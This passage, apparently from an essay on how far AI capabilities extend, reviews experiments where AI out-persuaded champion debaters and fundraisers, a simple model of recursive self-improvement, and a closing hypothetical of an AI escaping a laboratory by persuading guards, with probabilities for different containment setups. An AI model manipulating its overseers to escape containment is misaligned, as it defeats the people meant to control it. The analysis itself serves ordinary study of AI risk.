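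The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Some of them later practised with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Speed mattered here too, because it let the AI make many more factual claims in one conversation. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

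In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 21 pence more per person than the control chat, and the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more.

None of this tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and many people are happy to give a pound to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, so they didn't invent it afterwards. A fair test would involve something people really want to keep, such as a month's wages or a password, and compare AI with the people who are best at getting it, perhaps professional fraudsters. Such a test would be difficult to run ethically.

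But the results weaken the reason for the prediction. If trained people were near the limit of persuasion in general, AI should not have beaten champion debaters so clearly at changing opinions. Self-interest could plausibly create a separate limit, since people may defend their savings more carefully than their views on policy, but this needs its own evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested only written conversations between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker might do better than their debaters.

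### Treating every force as unlimited

The writer and AI researcher Katja Grace warned about the opposite error in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suggested that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force that isn't zero as "arbitrarily intense". For example, if AI can help to improve AI, they assume that this feedback will be as strong as possible. They may also dismiss a regulation as worthless because it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. Grace called her suggestion a weak guess that might well be unfair.

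Her example of feedback shows why the amounts matter. Suppose that an AI system makes itself 10% better, and that each improvement leads to another one $r$ times as large. If $r$ is below 1, the improvements add up to

$$10\%\times(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{10\%}{1-r}.$$

With $r=0.5$ the system ends up 20% better, and with $r=0.9$ it ends up twice as good. If $r$ is 1 or more, the improvements continue until something else runs out, such as electricity or useful data. A feedback loop implies only that $r$ is above zero, so anyone who predicts an explosion of intelligence needs a reason to think that $r$ will reach 1 and stay there.

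AI's ability to persuade is also limited. In the experiments on policy, 48% of the people who began by opposing a view supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. That is a big advantage, but more than half of the opponents who talked to AI still did not support the view. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later.

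How dangerous a limited ability is depends on the task. Suppose an AI system is trying to escape from a laboratory with five guards, and has a 48% chance of persuading each one to help, independently of the others. Its chance of escaping is $0.48^5$, or about 3%, if it needs all five guards, but $1-0.52^5$, or about 96%, if any one of them can let it out.
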